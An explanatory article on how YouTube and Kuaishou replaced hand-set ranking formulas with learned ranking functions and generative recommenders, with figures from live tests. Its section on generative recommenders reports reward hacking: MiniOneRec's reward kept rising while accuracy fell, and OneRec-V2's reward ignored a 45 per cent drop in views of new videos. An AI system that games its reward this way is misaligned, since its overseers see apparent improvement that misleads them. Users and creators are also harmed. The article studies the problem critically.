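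When the team set the value of leaving to zero, the part of the main measure that came from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2 per cent, but the measure as a whole fell by 0.46 per cent. Engineers who looked only at the results from watch-page recommendations would therefore have chosen the worse system.

All these tests lasted about a week and used the same kind of satisfaction measure that the function is trained to maximise. They show that the function does better on that kind of measure than the old formula did, but they are weak evidence that viewers were more satisfied. Christakopoulou and colleagues had also checked their results against likes, dislikes and dismissals, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

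### Keeping other objectives within limits

The system multiplies the expected lift in each of the other objectives by a weight and adds the results to the main objective's expected lift. When the weights were fixed, the balance between objectives shifted whenever engineers changed the model, even if the change had nothing to do with the objectives. The engineers then had to search for new weights.

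The system now updates these weights itself. Occasionally it moves a random candidate to the top of a list and records what the viewer does. These examples depend less on the ranker's choices than the rest of the log does. The system uses them to calculate how strongly its combined score correlates with each secondary reward. Engineers set a minimum for each of these correlations, and the algorithm searches for weights that meet the minimums while affecting the main objective as little as possible.

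Suppose the minimum correlation for an objective is 0.10. If ranking by satisfaction alone gives a correlation of 0.12, the objective's weight stays at zero. If a new version of the model lowers the correlation to 0.07, the weight rises until the correlation reaches 0.10.

In one comparison, a change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15 per cent under fixed weights and by 1.46 per cent under the new method.

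This limit applies to the ranking score and does not directly constrain what happens to viewers. If one objective were to avoid dismissals, for instance, dismissals could become more common across the whole catalogue with little change in the correlation, and YouTube would have to detect the increase some other way.

### YouTube's system in 2026

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest recent account of how the parts of the ranking system connect. The large multitask network, which they call the User Engagement Model, passes its predictions to a policy trained with reinforcement learning to choose what to recommend. Any neural network in the policy, such as the Learned Ranking Function, is usually much smaller than the User Engagement Model.

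Their paper is mainly about what the policy cannot learn from separate predictions. This table gives the full figures for its example of clicks and saves:

| | Save | No save |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 5% | 15% |
| No click | 5% | 75% |

An ordinary multitask model gives the policy only the totals for clicks and saves. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to 10 per cent of people doing both, so the policy can't determine the actual share from them.

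The missing information is the covariance, which measures how far two responses occur together:

covariance = P(click and save) − P(click) × P(save)

Here it is 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.03.

The remedy is to add a head that predicts the missing term. For two yes-or-no responses, the three terms are the chance of each response and the chance of both, which together determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. If the model already predicts clicks and saves, the new head predicts the chance of both. If it predicts watches, and likes only among people who watched, it can already calculate the chance of both, so the new head predicts likes among everyone. Predicting every combination of 20 responses would take about a million numbers, but there are only 190 pairs.

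The new heads could help in two ways. Training them might improve the layers that all the tasks share, making the old predictions more accurate. Giving the new predictions to the policy might also help it make better choices. Zhang and colleagues test these effects separately, first training the new heads while withholding their output from the policy, and later passing the output on.

YouTube added four heads to the watch-next panel, for continuation, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Earlier versions of these heads had learned only from cases that met a watch requirement. Valued watch time rose by 0.19 per cent on the panel (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.23) and by 0.08 per cent across YouTube (0.04 to 0.12). In the same test, low-quality impressions fell by 0.42 per cent. If the panel supplied about two-fifths of all valued watch time and nothing else changed, its increase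 alone would produce the smaller site-wide figure, so that figure does not mean that the panel took viewing from elsewhere.

Only the first phase is complete for the panel, so these gains came from better predictions; the panel's policy had not yet used the new information about which responses occur together. On the homepage, the policy did begin to receive this information, from 11 added heads. Low-quality impressions then fell by 0.64 per cent (0.43 to 0.86), while engagement with the homepage rose by only 0.03 per cent (0.00 to 0.07). The extra information seems to have done more to remove poor suggestions than to increase use.

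Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to get the same benefit, duplicating existing heads and giving them more weight in training, but neither helped.

YouTube withholds the exact definitions of the measures. The paper warns that even "valued watch time" may refer to a proprietary variant, so its results may not be based on the public definition, which uses four- and five-star ratings. It also mentions a head called "Bad Watch", which became slightly more accurate after the change. The name suggests YouTube predicts which viewings will be bad, but the paper doesn't explain what makes a viewing bad or how much the prediction lowers a video's score.

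### Learned ranking at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has published more about replacing its formula. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, started from a hand-set formula that multiplied functions of the predictions, much like YouTube's in 2019. They objected that people show approval in different ways, so a single set of weights is inaccurate for some users. New users were more than twice as likely as the most active ones to follow an account, and people tended to keep watching film and entertainment clips but to like or save music.

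Their replacement processes the roughly 500 candidates for a request together. It learns from two kinds of comparison. When a viewer has responded to two videos, the model learns to rank higher the one that drew more kinds of positive response. It also learns to agree with the order that each separate prediction, such as the predicted chance of a comment, would give.

These orders conflict, so each needs a weight in training. The system sets the weight by comparing the last version of the model with the current one:

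weight = previous performance / current performance

Training puts more weight on tasks whose performance has recently dropped. If performance on comments drops from 0.50 to 0.45 while performance on watch time rises from 0.50 to 0.55, comments get a weight of 1.11 and watch time gets 0.91.

In live tests on two of Kuaishou's feeds, the learned ranker raised time spent in the app by 1.39 and 1.20 per cent over the old formula. Likes rose by 0.44 per cent in one feed and fell by 0.27 per cent in the other. A learned ranker can still balance these signals poorly. When He and colleagues replaced the self-adjusting weights with fixed ones, watch time rose by 1.69 per cent, more than with the full system, but comments fell by 7.4 per cent and shares by 8.1 per cent.

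They also found that models that had become more accurate at predicting both watch time and interactions raised watch time in live use but reduced interactions. They attribute this to people's limited time. Suppose someone has 20 seconds, and the candidates are a 20-second video with a 0.8 chance of an interaction, a 10-second one with 0.7 and a 5-second one with 0.4. Ranking by the chance of an interaction fills the session with the first video, for an expected 0.8 interactions. Showing the two shorter videos instead brings an expected 1.1 and leaves 5 seconds. The team therefore divided each predicted interaction by the predicted watch time. Without this step, shares fell by 10.8 per cent.

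The correction suits a company that wants more interactions, but it also favours short videos that prompt a quick tap. He and colleagues report that more people kept returning over seven days. They give no survey ratings, so it is unclear whether viewers liked the new mix of videos better.

Search offers a plainer sign of failure, which is the user rewording their query. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a learned combination function for short-video search that gives no satisfaction reward when this happens. Watch-next ranking lacks this signal because viewers don't enter a query.

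### Generative recommenders and reward hacking

PLUM, YouTube's adapted version of Gemini, is a generative recommender that produces codes for videos much as a language model produces words. It only supplies candidates, which a separate ranker still puts in order. Kuaishou's *OneRec* (2025) replaces the separate stages with one model that generates the list for a session.

Such a model has no final formula in which to weigh likes against minutes, so the weighing happens in the reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a second network that turns a viewer's likely responses to a video into a single preference score. During training, the recommender generates 512 videos for each of a sample of users. It then becomes more likely to generate those that score above the average for their group, according to:

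advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Kuaishou also adds rewards for its own needs, such as commercial ones, and for producing codes that belong to real videos. Reinforcement learning had made the model produce more codes that matched no video. The preference score is personal to each viewer, but engineers still choose how much each response counts when they train the network that produces it.

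Using a second model as the judge allows reward hacking, in which the recommender raises its reward without making better recommendations. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source system, tested another recommender's scores as part of the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the developers suspect reward hacking. They saw the drop because they also measured accuracy separately, but a company with only the reward to go by would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

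Kuaishou's engineers acknowledge in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) that their reward model was vulnerable to the same problem, though they don't document a case. Their alternative bases the reward on real viewings. It ranks the playing time of each viewing against the same person's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter get a reward of +1, those with a dislike or similar response get −1, and the rest get 0.

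The table compares the two rewards in live tests on the main Kuaishou app. Both tested systems used the OneRec-V2 design, and the changes are relative to the first version of OneRec.

| Measure | Preference score | Playing time and dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% |
| Shares | +12.02% | +0.80% |

The preference score, which includes many responses, mainly increased interactions. The reward based on playing time did slightly better on time in the app and much worse on interactions. This pattern matches what each reward measures, but the two versions also learned from different samples of recommendations, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

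The technical report is only partly right to argue that real feedback mitigates reward hacking because it directly reflects users' preferences. The recommender can no longer exploit a second model's mistakes, but playing time is itself a proxy for those preferences. A video that keeps postponing its ending can still reach the top quarter.

Another test showed a harm that neither reward measured. When OneRec-V2 handled every request for 1 per cent of users, likes rose by 15 per cent and comments by 29 per cent on the main app, but views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little or no viewing history, fell by 45 per cent. On a lighter version of the app, those views fell by 37 per cent. New video makers would struggle to find an audience on such a service. Kuaishou's deployed version learned only from viewers' responses, so its reward did nothing to prevent this. The result illustrates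 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's point about attributes missing from an objective.

There seem to be no public reports of reward hacking in YouTube's generative recommender. PLUM learns from videos that people clicked, so it has less chance to exploit a judge's errors, though it can still inherit the flaws of clicks as a training signal.

Meta takes a different approach in *NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A model interprets video frames and text to work out what a viewer might logically want after the current video, such as the second part of a story or the answer to a riddle. It then searches for matching videos and checks that they follow on. Adding these videos as candidates raised watch time by 0.53 per cent. This could spare viewers from searching for part two, but it might also reward people who split one video into several.

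### Where the value judgement now lies

In the 2019 formula, the weight on ratings set how much viewing time a better rating could make up for. In the Learned Ranking Function, that tradeoff results indirectly from the definition of satisfaction, the minimum correlations for the other objectives and the discount on later rewards, and it can differ between viewers. People at YouTube still choose all three. Wu and colleagues report that they tuned the settings for the reward and its constraints in live experiments, but someone must still decide which result to prefer when two measures disagree.

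The new arrangement has advantages even for someone who distrusts YouTube. A minimum correlation keeps roughly the same meaning when the model is updated, while the meaning of a fixed weight can change each time. A minimum correlation is also easier to debate in public, since a regulator could reasonably ask that a ranking take dismissals into account to at least a certain degree but would have little basis for demanding an exponent of 1.3.

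Publishing the formula would reveal much less than it once did. Readers would learn less from all of the roughly ten thousand numbers in YouTube's ranking network than from X's short table. To understand what the network rewards, they would need the definition of the reward, the list of secondary objectives with their minimums, and the results of experiments that varied each one.

YouTube has released none of these, so outsiders cannot check how much of the satisfaction reward comes from survey answers and how much from predictions of those answers, or whether any secondary objective concerns accuracy or harm to other people. They also cannot tell whether the demotion of borderline videos changes the learned score, overrides it afterwards or is applied as a constraint. Finally, they cannot verify that the reported gains in valued watch time would appear in a fresh survey of viewers, or that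 the gains lasted beyond the test.

Zhang and colleagues suggest eventually merging the User Engagement Model and the policy into one network, with the policy drawing directly on the model's internal layers. This may make the system even harder to examine. Engineers or an auditor with access could now raise the predicted chance of a dismissal and see how far a video falls in the list. In a merged network, that prediction might no longer be a separate input that anyone could change.
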